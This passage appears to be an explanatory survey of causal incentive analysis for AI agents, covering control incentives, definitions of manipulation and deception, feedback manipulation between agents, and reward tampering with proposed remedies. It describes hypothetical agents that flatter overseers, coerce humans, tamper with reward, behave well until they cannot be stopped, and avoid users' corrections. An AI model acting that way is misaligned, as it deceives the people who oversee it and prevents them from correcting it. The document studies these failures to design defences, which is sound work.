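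A graph admits positive value of control for X when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. Decision analysts already knew that X had to be upstream of some utility, but the minimal reduction rules out more variables. Mr Jones's newspaper is upstream of his lawn because a careless policy could make his watering depend on it. But the only path from the newspaper to the lawn uses a nonrequisite link, which the minimal reduction removes, so he gains nothing by controlling when the newspaper arrives.

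The soundness proof again uses the lemma about requisite observations. Giving X a new function leaves the graph unchanged, so the new model also has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to utility, that policy achieves the same utility with the old function, so the agent gains nothing by controlling X.

The completeness proof has two cases. If the path to utility doesn't pass through the decision, the proof uses a model in which X is 0 and every later variable on the path copies it, so setting X to 1 raises utility by 1. If the path does pass through the decision, the proof uses the coin model with X stuck at 0, which leaves the agent with no useful observation. Setting X to 1 restores the signal and raises the attainable utility from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore gain from controlling a variable, such as the focus of a camera,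 whose only effect on reward comes from improving what the agent sees.

### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control does not depend on whether the agent has any means of control. The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used it to define an "intervention incentive", and used value of information to define an "observation incentive". These definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Carey and colleagues objected that, under the first, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although no move it can play would achieve that. Under the second, a pilot would have an observation incentive on the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

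Carey and colleagues therefore defined the "response incentive", which requires a route from the variable to the decision, and the "control incentive", which requires a route from the decision through the variable to utility. The 2021 paper renamed the second the "instrumental control incentive" and returned to the traditional names for the two older quantities.

The definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value X would take if the decision were d. Let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some possible observation o and some alternative decision d such that:

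E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

Statisticians call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect, which is the part of the decision's effect on utility that goes through X.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, consider a recommender that chooses one post for one user and maximises the chance of a click. A neutral post leaves the user's opinion moderate, while a polarising post makes it strong. The chance of a click depends on both the post and the opinion:

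| Post | Moderate opinion | Strong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The neutral post earns 0.5 and the polarising post 0.8, so the optimal policy is to polarise. If the agent showed the polarising post but the user's opinion stayed where the neutral post would have left it, the chance of a click would be 0.4. This differs from 0.8, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

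The polarising post's advantage comes from changing the user's opinion. Switching from the neutral to the polarising post while the user's opinion stays moderate lowers the chance of a click by 0.1. The change in opinion then raises it by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the effect on opinion, the recommender would choose the neutral post.

The opinion in this example has no value of control because the recommender can already reliably make it strong. If the polarising post worked only nine times out of ten, the recommender's expected reward would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and the value of control would be 0.04. Value of control measures how much more the agent could get with extra power, so it can be small or zero where the agent already strongly influences a person.

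The graphical criterion is that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The criterion is sound because if there is no path from the decision to X, X_d always equals X, and if there is no path from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal. To prove completeness, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that utility equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1. The optimal decision is 1, but holding X at the value it would take under decision 0 reduces utility to 0.

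Everitt and colleagues draw a fuller recommender diagram that includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. The original opinions and the model both admit positive value of control, although the recommender's choice of post can't affect either. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks admit an instrumental control incentive. Some redesigned objectives remove the incentive to control the user's opinions by cutting the path from the influenced opinions to the reward.

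A graph can meet the graphical criterion for an incentive even when a particular model with that graph lacks the incentive. Suppose a neutral post gets a click with chance 0.5 and a polarising one with chance 0.8, whatever the user's opinion is. An analyst who isn't sure of this would still draw the arrow from opinion to clicks, so the graph admits an incentive on opinion. But this model has no such incentive, because the polarising post earns 0.8 with either opinion.

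An instrumental control incentive also doesn't mean that the agent will change anything. If the polarising post's chance with a strong opinion in the table were 0.45 instead of 0.8, the neutral post would be best, at 0.5. The neutral post would earn only 0.3 if the opinion were what the polarising post would have made it. The incentive is therefore still present, but the agent now does better by leaving the opinion moderate.

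The effect through X can even harm the agent. If the polarising post's chance with a moderate opinion is raised from 0.4 to 0.9 in the original table, the recommender still polarises, because 0.8 is higher than 0.5, but it would do better if the user's opinion stayed moderate. The definition counts this case too, since it requires only that the two expected utilities differ. An analyst who wants to know whether an agent gains by changing someone's opinion therefore has to compute the sign of the effect. Everitt and colleagues note that Kleiman-Weiner and others' (2015) definition of intention is more selective, because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. However, Everitt and colleagues don't consider that definition properly formalised.

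### Four tests on one diagram

The lecture example from Carey and colleagues shows how the tests differ. In an extended version of it, the lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. She knows how many graduate students are in the class and has read the reviews of her latest paper. The number of graduate students and student illness both affect attendance, but she can't know in advance who will be ill. Applying the four graphical criteria gives:

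| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graduate students | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student illness | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paper reviews | No | No | No | No |
| Attendance | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the graph admits the incentive. The lecturer would like to know about illness and prevent it, but she can do neither, so illness has no direct role in shaping her policy. Value of information doesn't apply to attendance because attendance is downstream of her decision. Attendance is also the only one of the four variables that she can influence.

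An agent might be able to see an overseer's current instruction but not change it, as with the graduate students. The overseer's later ratings could be like attendance. The same person can therefore appear in several rows, so the analyst has to test each variable separately.

### Side effects and stand-ins

An agent can influence a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it. In the model where clicks do not depend on the user's opinion, the recommender still chooses the polarising post, and the user ends up with a strong opinion. The strong opinion is a side effect, since the recommender would receive just as much reward if the opinion stayed moderate.

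Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. It describes an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. The idea also appears in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a revised version of the 2020 paper, and has a sound and complete graphical criterion. An agent can have an impact on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision to that variable, but the path doesn't have to continue to utility.

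This distinction may not matter much to the person affected, because if the polarising post does harm, it does the same harm whether or not the recommender gains from it. It matters more to whoever has to fix the system. If the recommender gains by changing opinion, designers can remove its reason to polarise by cutting the path from opinion to reward. If the change in opinion is a side effect, there is no such path to cut, so they have to discourage the post itself or penalise its effect.

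Side effects can also be systematic. Carey and colleagues warn that finding no incentive on one variable is only meaningful in practice if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose angry users click more and opinions don't affect clicks at all, but the posts that make people angry also harden their opinions. The graph has no path through opinion to reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the incentive on anger still leads the recommender to choose posts that harden opinions. An analyst who tests only the opinion node would miss this effect.

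### Strength and imperfect agents

The graphical criteria don't require numbers, which is useful when nobody knows how strongly a post affects an opinion. For the same reason, they can't compare the strength of two incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the recommender example, holding the opinion fixed reduced the chance of a click from 0.8 to 0.4. If the chance had fallen only to 0.799, the graph would be the same and there would still be an incentive under the definition.

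With a full model, the analyst can calculate how large an incentive is. Value of information and value of control are already quantities, and the analyst can subtract one side of the instrumental control definition from the other. But that subtraction requires the chance of a click after a polarising post when the user's opinion stays moderate, a combination that never occurs in the recommender's own data. Carey notes that natural indirect effects have drawn criticism for this reason. They combine what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another, and identifying them takes assumptions that no experiment could test, although analysts can often calculate bounds. The graphical criterion avoids the problem because it doesn't require calculating the effect.

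The definitions also refer to optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal. This matters less for instrumental control incentives, because their soundness proof works for any policy. If no path runs from the decision through the overseer's beliefs to reward, even a badly trained agent can't gain reward by changing those beliefs, though it may still change them by accident.

The response criterion gives a weaker guarantee, because ruling out a response incentive shows only that some optimal policy doesn't respond. The university's model could still learn to use gender, perhaps because of a coincidence in its training data, even though gender doesn't help predict grades. Similarly, if obeying and ignoring a command earn the same reward, there is no response incentive on the command, and training could produce either behaviour. A designer who wants reliable obedience needs that incentive,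 but can't establish from the graph that it is present.

### Several decisions

All four proofs are for diagrams with a single decision, which can be one action or a whole policy. Some questions need a diagram with several decisions, for instance whether an agent that will write three reports benefits from an observation before writing the second.

Carey explains that a diagram has perfect recall if, at every decision, the agent knows all its earlier decisions and what it observed when making them. A diagram with a single decision always has perfect recall. Solubility is a weaker condition that lets the agent forget information that no longer helps it choose well. For example, a shop manager who orders umbrellas and then bread can forget the weather forecast before ordering the bread, if weather affects only umbrella sales.

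Analysts can solve a soluble diagram backwards by finding the best rule for the last decision, treating it as fixed, and then moving to the previous decision. In 2022, Chris van Merwijk and others used solubility to extend the results on value of information to diagrams with several decisions. According to Carey, their criterion is complete for all soluble diagrams, including every diagram with perfect recall.

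In an insoluble diagram, the best rule for each decision can depend on the rule for the other. For example, if two friends without phones lose each other in a city, each should go wherever the other is likely to go. Working backwards fails because neither choice can be settled first.

The three-round report diagram that includes the reader's beliefs is insoluble. When the agent writes its second report, it sees the current state of the work but has no record of its first report. Remembering the first report could help, because that report may have changed the reader's beliefs, which affect the second score. Giving the agent a record of all its earlier observations and reports would restore perfect recall, and the 2022 criterion would apply. The record might also make flattery more effective, since the agent would know what it had already told the reader.

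No complete criterion exists yet for insoluble diagrams. In many of them, the strongest existing criterion can't show that an observation is useless. Carey proves that, for one class of these diagrams, the observation can be material under some choice of functions and probabilities. Outside that class, when the criterion doesn't rule out a benefit, an analyst can't tell whether the diagram allows one or the criterion is too weak.

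## When influence counts as manipulation or deception

A teacher changes what students believe, so an instrumental control incentive on someone's beliefs can't be enough for manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which needs an incentive to change students' beliefs to be useful. Some researchers nevertheless count all intentional influence on people as manipulation, which would include teaching. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that people can consent to this, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

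### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation using four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into one definition because each is hard to measure and most create problems whether a definition includes or excludes them.

In their usage, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. A recommender that earns reward from clicks has an incentive to make its users more predictable. A network with random weights has no such incentive, although it could still produce manipulative messages by an enormous coincidence. The analyst also has to look beyond the objective, because a language model trained to imitate internet text can learn manipulation from the text even though its objective doesn't refer to anyone's reaction.

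Requiring intent for manipulation separates systematic patterns from accidents. If a recommender trying out actions at random shows a user an upsetting post once, the post may be harmful and may even raise the reward, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. If the recommender keeps choosing such posts and changes tactics when they stop working, it looks more like a system that plans how its behaviour will affect its objective, which is roughly what Carroll and colleagues mean by intent. They stress that the word implies nothing about a system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. The requirement is open to dispute even for people, since Baron, whom they cite, argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

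Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A viewer may keep watching a long video series because of the hours already spent on it, without noticing that the recommender exploits this tendency. If a user asks for help with maths, knows what the recommender is doing and agrees to it, Carroll and colleagues would call the influence persuasion. If someone knows about the influence but doesn't agree to it, they call it coercion. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people, who may misunderstand the system or say yes because the question suggests it. It is also unclear whether covertness requires a person to be unaware of the system's existence, its training or how it makes decisions.

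Manipulation seems to matter because it harms people, yet some apparent manipulation does good. Making donation the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, mostly because people don't bother to opt out. Critics reply that bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm. To measure harm, an analyst also needs to know how the person would have fared without the influence. The person's earlier state is a poor comparison, since people change anyway and a news service is supposed to update their beliefs. The analyst could instead imagine what the person would have seen without the recommender, which could be random posts, a competitor's posts or no platform at all. The choice among these depends partly on values.

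In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and others tried to define manipulation without referring to intent. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the definition required that the human's response benefit the agent, and that the agent bypass the human's deliberation, the human have a faulty mental state, or the consequences be bad. Kenton and others conceded that this might include a harmless story that plays on its readers' emotions. They were particularly concerned about an agent manipulating people into giving it better feedback, or persuading a gatekeeper to allow it more freedom, such as internet access.

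Definitions of manipulation from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about which elements matter. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds that usage varies by field. In medicine, manipulation may mean undermining a patient's consent through deception, while in law it may mean inducing someone to do something they didn't originally intend. Read literally, the legal definition would include good advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises covertness, defining manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead requires a process that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often but not always covertly.

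These definitions can differ on whether a case counts as manipulation. Suppose a companion app announces that it will try to make a lonely user feel guilty about logging off, and then succeeds. The user fully understands what is happening, so a definition based on awareness excludes the case, while one based on exploiting weaknesses includes it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had already warned against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, while accepting covertness as a good proxy. The warning seems right for overseers too, because an overseer who knows that flattery works on her may still give a flattering report a higher score.

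### Intention as a test on a causal model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent precisely enough to calculate. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the other action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

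For the formal version, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ another policy it could have followed. Choose some variables Y and, for each one, a set of settings of the model's random inputs. In those settings, hold Y at the values it would have under π. The agent intentionally causes those values if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y held fixed]

and no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. Allowing several variables covers people who act for several reasons, such as a donor who wants to help, to look good and to save tax, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these. Requiring the smallest choice keeps out side effects, such as the charity's newsletter.

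In the earlier numerical example, a flattering report scored 7.8 on average and a plain one 7.4. The reader was generous after a plain report if a random number from 1 to 10 was 1 or 2, and after flattery if it was 9 or lower. Generosity is worth 2 points, so guaranteeing it at one more number would raise the plain report's average by 0.2. Guaranteeing it at any two numbers from 3 to 9 would raise the average to 7.8, the same as flattery. The agent therefore intentionally makes the reader generous when the number is between 3 and 9. It doesn't do so at 1 or 2, because she would have been generous after a plain report anyway.

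Ward and colleagues prove that a graph allows intention under exactly the same condition as an instrumental control incentive, but the two can differ in a particular model. In one version of the earlier recommender example, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion even though changing it cuts the polarising post's chance of a click from 0.9 to 0.8. The recommender doesn't intend the change, because guaranteeing a strong opinion would leave the neutral post with only a 0.3 chance of a click.

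The same calculation gives a worse answer in the original version, where the recommender polarises only because doing so changes the user's opinion. Even if the user were guaranteed to hold a strong opinion, the neutral post would stay at 0.3, far below 0.8, so the definition classifies the changed opinion as a side effect. It can therefore miss influence that benefits the system only in combination with the action that produced it, as when a single message creates a fear and sells the remedy.

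Intent also doesn't distinguish helping from manipulating. In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and they watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive. The system gets a reward of 1 when the user watches. Its average reward is 1 if it matches each user's taste or shows everyone addictive content, and 0.5 if it shows everyone comedy. Compared with showing everyone comedy, both of the other policies intentionally cause drama fans to watch. To tell those two policies apart, an analyst would have to add another variable to the model, such as the user's craving, and decide whether it is harmful.

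### Reading intention from behaviour

The formal definition uses the agent's beliefs and utility, which outsiders often can't inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions give the same result if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and keeps its policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

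Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version of the definition of intention to existing results on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Di Langosco and others had found in 2022 that an agent trained this way ignored a coin placed in front of it and kept running to the end. Guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin didn't change its behaviour, so the coin alone was not the reason it ran to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They admit that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes, as the full definition requires.

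They also tried the test on GPT-4, using conversations in which they changed one detail:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it intended to get the user medical help.
- Instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but continued if the user mentioned an apple.
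- Told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first, then moved on. The test therefore picks up intermediate goals as well as final ones.

Another conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge.

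This is a serious problem for testing language models, because any change to a prompt can also change what the model infers about the situation. Ward and colleagues present individual conversations, not rates over many trials, so their results illustrate a method more than they measure GPT-4, a model from 2023. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the behavioural definition may attribute intent to any system that adapts. A thermostat that switches off the boiler when someone lights a fire would then count as intending to warm the room.

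A more basic objection is that words such as "believes" and "intends" encourage people to imagine a human mind inside the machine. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning about this and reply that a behavioural test gives the words a precise meaning without any claim about inner experience. Even with such a definition, testers have to assume that the agent represents the situation with roughly the same variables as they do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it always will. A system could plan in terms that match no human concept, so its planning wouldn't look like an attempt to influence anyone, even if it resulted in influence. They suggest that tools for examining a model's internal workings might help.

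### When the overseer also decides

The reader of the agent's reports also makes decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced structural causal games for situations with more than one decision-maker. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes, and once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model. A second layer of the graph has a node for each decision rule, and its arrows can form loops because one agent's best rule often depends on another's. Benthall and Lujan list honesty, deception and manipulation among the concepts researchers have since defined with such frameworks.

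Hammond and colleagues' main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not how hard they work. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. This game has three kinds:

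| Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates, and others with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and others with probability at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without one, so either choice is optimal. A lazy worker gets 3 with a degree and 4 without, so does not go to university. A third of the workers without degrees are hard-working. Hiring a worker without a degree gives the firm an average of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3, and rejecting one gives the same, so hiring some of them is also optimal. In this equilibrium a degree proves that a worker is hard-working, because the cost of university deters lazy workers from getting one.

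According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Suppose we change the numbers in Hammond and colleagues' example so that one lazy worker discovers a course that costs him only 0.5. The hiring system is still using the rule from the middle row, so a degree now gets him 4.5 instead of 4. He takes the course, and the system treats him as certainly hard-working. If the system were guaranteed to reach that conclusion without the degree, he would skip the course and get 5. He therefore intends to cause a belief he knows is false, which makes this deception even though his degree is real and he has told no lie.

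Taking the cheap course helps the lazy worker only as long as the firm doesn't adapt. If every lazy worker could take it and the firm knew, the firm could no longer learn anything from a degree. A diagram with the hiring system as a fixed part of the environment would include the lazy worker's gain but leave out the firm's response. Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, its system ignores degrees and hires everyone, and the worker gets 4.25 on average. If the firm doesn't know and its system keeps the middle row's rule, the worker gets 3.75. Similarly, the effect of an agent's polished reports depends on whether the overseer knows how easily the agent can polish them.

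Counterfactuals are harder to answer in games than with one agent. In the middle row, the equilibrium determines how often the system hires workers without degrees, but not whether it would have hired a particular rejected worker if she had got a degree in some other equilibrium. Many models fit the same policies but can imply different answers to such questions, so Hammond and colleagues have to add an assumption about how each agent randomises. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a review of causal and game-theoretic models, leaves out counterfactuals in games because their practical usefulness is under scrutiny. The difficulty affects definitions of deception because the intention test compares what happens under two policies with the same random inputs. Ward and colleagues' formal results also cover only a single decision.

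Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation need not produce a false belief. Addictive content can keep users watching even when they know exactly what it is. Their example of manipulation by true statements is less clear-cut. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane could tell you about real crashes. If the speaker thinks your flight is safe but wants you to conclude that it is dangerous, the true statements are also deceptive. If the speaker only wants to frighten you, they may be manipulative without being deceptive. A rule against an agent making false statements would permit both.

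### Feedback that teaches more than one agent

With several learning agents, one of them may gain by distorting the feedback that teaches another. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant that make vaccines. There are two types of vaccine, and a team's reward is

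R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the amounts of each type produced by both teams, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much the team's human values the first type. The assistants don't know θ and have to infer it from what the humans say. Each can make 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the other team's human does best to give in and withhold honest feedback. Her own assistant then learns the wrong reward.

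In an informal summary published under the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target with less utility. If the influence leaves the target better off, Ward calls it a cooperation incentive. Harm is easy to check in a game because the analyst has already written down everyone's utility. But the influence doesn't have to be covert or intended, and Ward counts side effects as influence. The vaccine threat is therefore manipulation under this definition, whereas Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion, because the human knows about the threat and doesn't agree to it.

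The proposed remedy is a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that all humans want similar things. Suppose an assistant's only information is that its own human prefers the first type, so θ is above 1/2. Making 90 of that type is better than making 50 of each only if 90θ is more than 50, which means θ must be above 5/9. Now suppose the assistant also assumes that the two humans' values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the other human honestly says that she prefers the second type, her θ is below 1/2, so the first human's must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. Making 50 of each is then better. At θ = 0.52, for example, it is worth 50, while making 90 of the first type is worth 46.8. The other human's honest answer is now useful to the assistant, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli find that threatening her is no longer optimal in this example.

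Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this is a temporary solution at best. Once the assistant has learned as much as it can about its reward, it gains nothing from the other human's answers and can start to manipulate her. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward agreed with both points and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling human preferences as changing over time, but he hadn't found a more robust solution. An agent that values someone's answers might also interrogate her to extract as much information as possible.

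Ward also proves that manipulation can make feedback useless to anyone trying to learn from it. Suppose a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes and doesn't care which person behaves in which way. People's behaviour then doesn't depend on their preferences, so an observer can't infer their preferences from it. In practice, feedback may remain partly useful, because few manipulators have that much control. An observer who can't tell whether people are being manipulated faces the same problem, even if no manipulation takes place.

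## Agents that can change their own reward or feedback

The diagram of the report-writing agent had no arrow into the scoring software, because the analyst assumed the agent couldn't alter it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) drops that assumption and treats the process that produces the reward as part of the environment. This process includes the program that computes the reward, the feedback people give to correct that program, and the sensor readings the program takes as input. An agent tampers with its reward if it raises the measured reward by changing this process instead of doing the task.

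Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written objective. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, mention an agent that was meant to stack blocks and earned reward for the height of a block's bottom face, so it could learn to flip the block over instead. The reward process works as written, but the designers wrote the wrong objective. An older name for tampering is wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the general term for exploiting flaws in a reward.

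### The path behind each kind of tampering

Let Θₜ be the reward function in use at step t. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by improving the state of the world. The table gives three other paths, in which Dₜ is the feedback that trains the reward function, Oₜ is the sensor reading, and Cₜ is the relation between the sensor reading and the world, such as whether anything covers the camera.

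| What the agent changes | Example | Path |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | An agent playing Super Mario uses a bug that lets players run their own code, and sets the score directly | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ |
| The feedback that trains it | An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update | A₁ → D₂ → Θ₂ → R₂ |
| The inputs it reads | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving | A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂ |

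The Super Mario bug is real, but the agents are hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues group the first two rows together because the reward function changes in both. I think it helps to separate them, because they need different defences. Locking the scoring software prevents the first but not the second, since an agent can still fool an overseer into changing the reward function through the proper channel.

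An agent may also influence its reward function without tampering with it, for instance when an overseer watches it work and then corrects the software. To call an influence tampering, the analyst has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions the designers expect it to match their intentions. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't include this information.

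Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock there earns +1 or −1 per step, and another does the same for the diamond. The agent can flip a setting by standing on its square. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. An optimal agent that maximises measured reward sets both to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area.

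*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable enough agent would find it optimal to tamper with its reward. An agent that satisfies requests earns reward only when it succeeds, whereas one that controls its reward signal can get the maximum at every step. People might shut down an agent they caught tampering, so the agent would gain by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Tampering can return more than honest work even after a delay. In the earlier flattery example, where steady honest work returned 70 at γ = 0.9, five rounds of honest work followed by a score of 10 forever would return about 88. The argument applies to agents that maximise future measured reward, so one response is to give the agent a different objective.

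### Judging plans by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. He proposed that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At step k, the agent then maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where the sum runs over all later steps t. The agent can't influence Θₖ, because Θₖ comes before its action at step k. Later reward functions no longer have arrows into the rewards the agent is maximising, which removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

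A new reward function would still change what the agent does later. If the agent takes this into account, its action can also affect reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. This gives it an incentive to preserve its present reward function, so that its future actions keep serving its present aims. In the grid, two rocks in the goal area earn 2 points a step under the initial settings. If the user corrects the settings, the agent will later bring in the diamond and leave the rocks out, which is worth −1 a step under the initial settings. The agent therefore walks around the user and collects rocks. It doesn't tamper with its settings, but it prevents the user from correcting a mistake in them.

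The alternative is an agent that plans as if all its future actions would follow the present reward function, although they will follow whatever function is in place at the time. In the grid, it expects to collect rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent collects the diamond. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to make agents indifferent to interruption.

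An agent that ignores later changes also won't protect its reward function from accidents or tampering by other people. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let users change it. For human oversight, letting users change it seems more important, at least while designers still expect to find mistakes.

Both results assume that certain arrows are missing from the causal diagram. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. The rewards must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed later. For an agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop.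 Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in June 2026. It decides which experiences a learning agent should learn from:

1. The agent takes an action and records the result, including the reward.
2. The method makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
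3. It scores both copies using the agent's present estimates of reward and long-term value.
4. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, an agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. An ordinary learner keeps pressing the cell, which moves the box down. The filter rejects experiences that lead to this behaviour. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 points and still move the box up, and the filter accepts all experiences.

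In ten runs on each of four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the ordinary learners exploited the faults, while the filtered learners performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of true return is always within ε of the correct value, the filter rejects any experience whose inclusion would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Getting an accurate estimate is the hard part. For the gridworlds, they first trained the agents in versions without the fault. For the robots, random movements provided enough clean data because they rarely triggered the faulty bonus. In a task where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the researchers gave the method a model of the world without the illusion, so that test provides little evidence about whether an agent could detect tampered inputs on its own.

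The filter also favours the values the agent learned first. If an agent started with the wrong settings in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, learning to collect diamonds would score badly by its current estimates, so the filter would probably reject the user's correction.

An agent may learn to tamper with its reward even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward signal modelled on bodily needs, with a provable cap on its total return. In both tasks, agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task. Solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked, so an analysis of optimal policies would not have predicted this. A modest penalty for the shortcut restored the intended behaviour.

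### Learning the reward without influencing it

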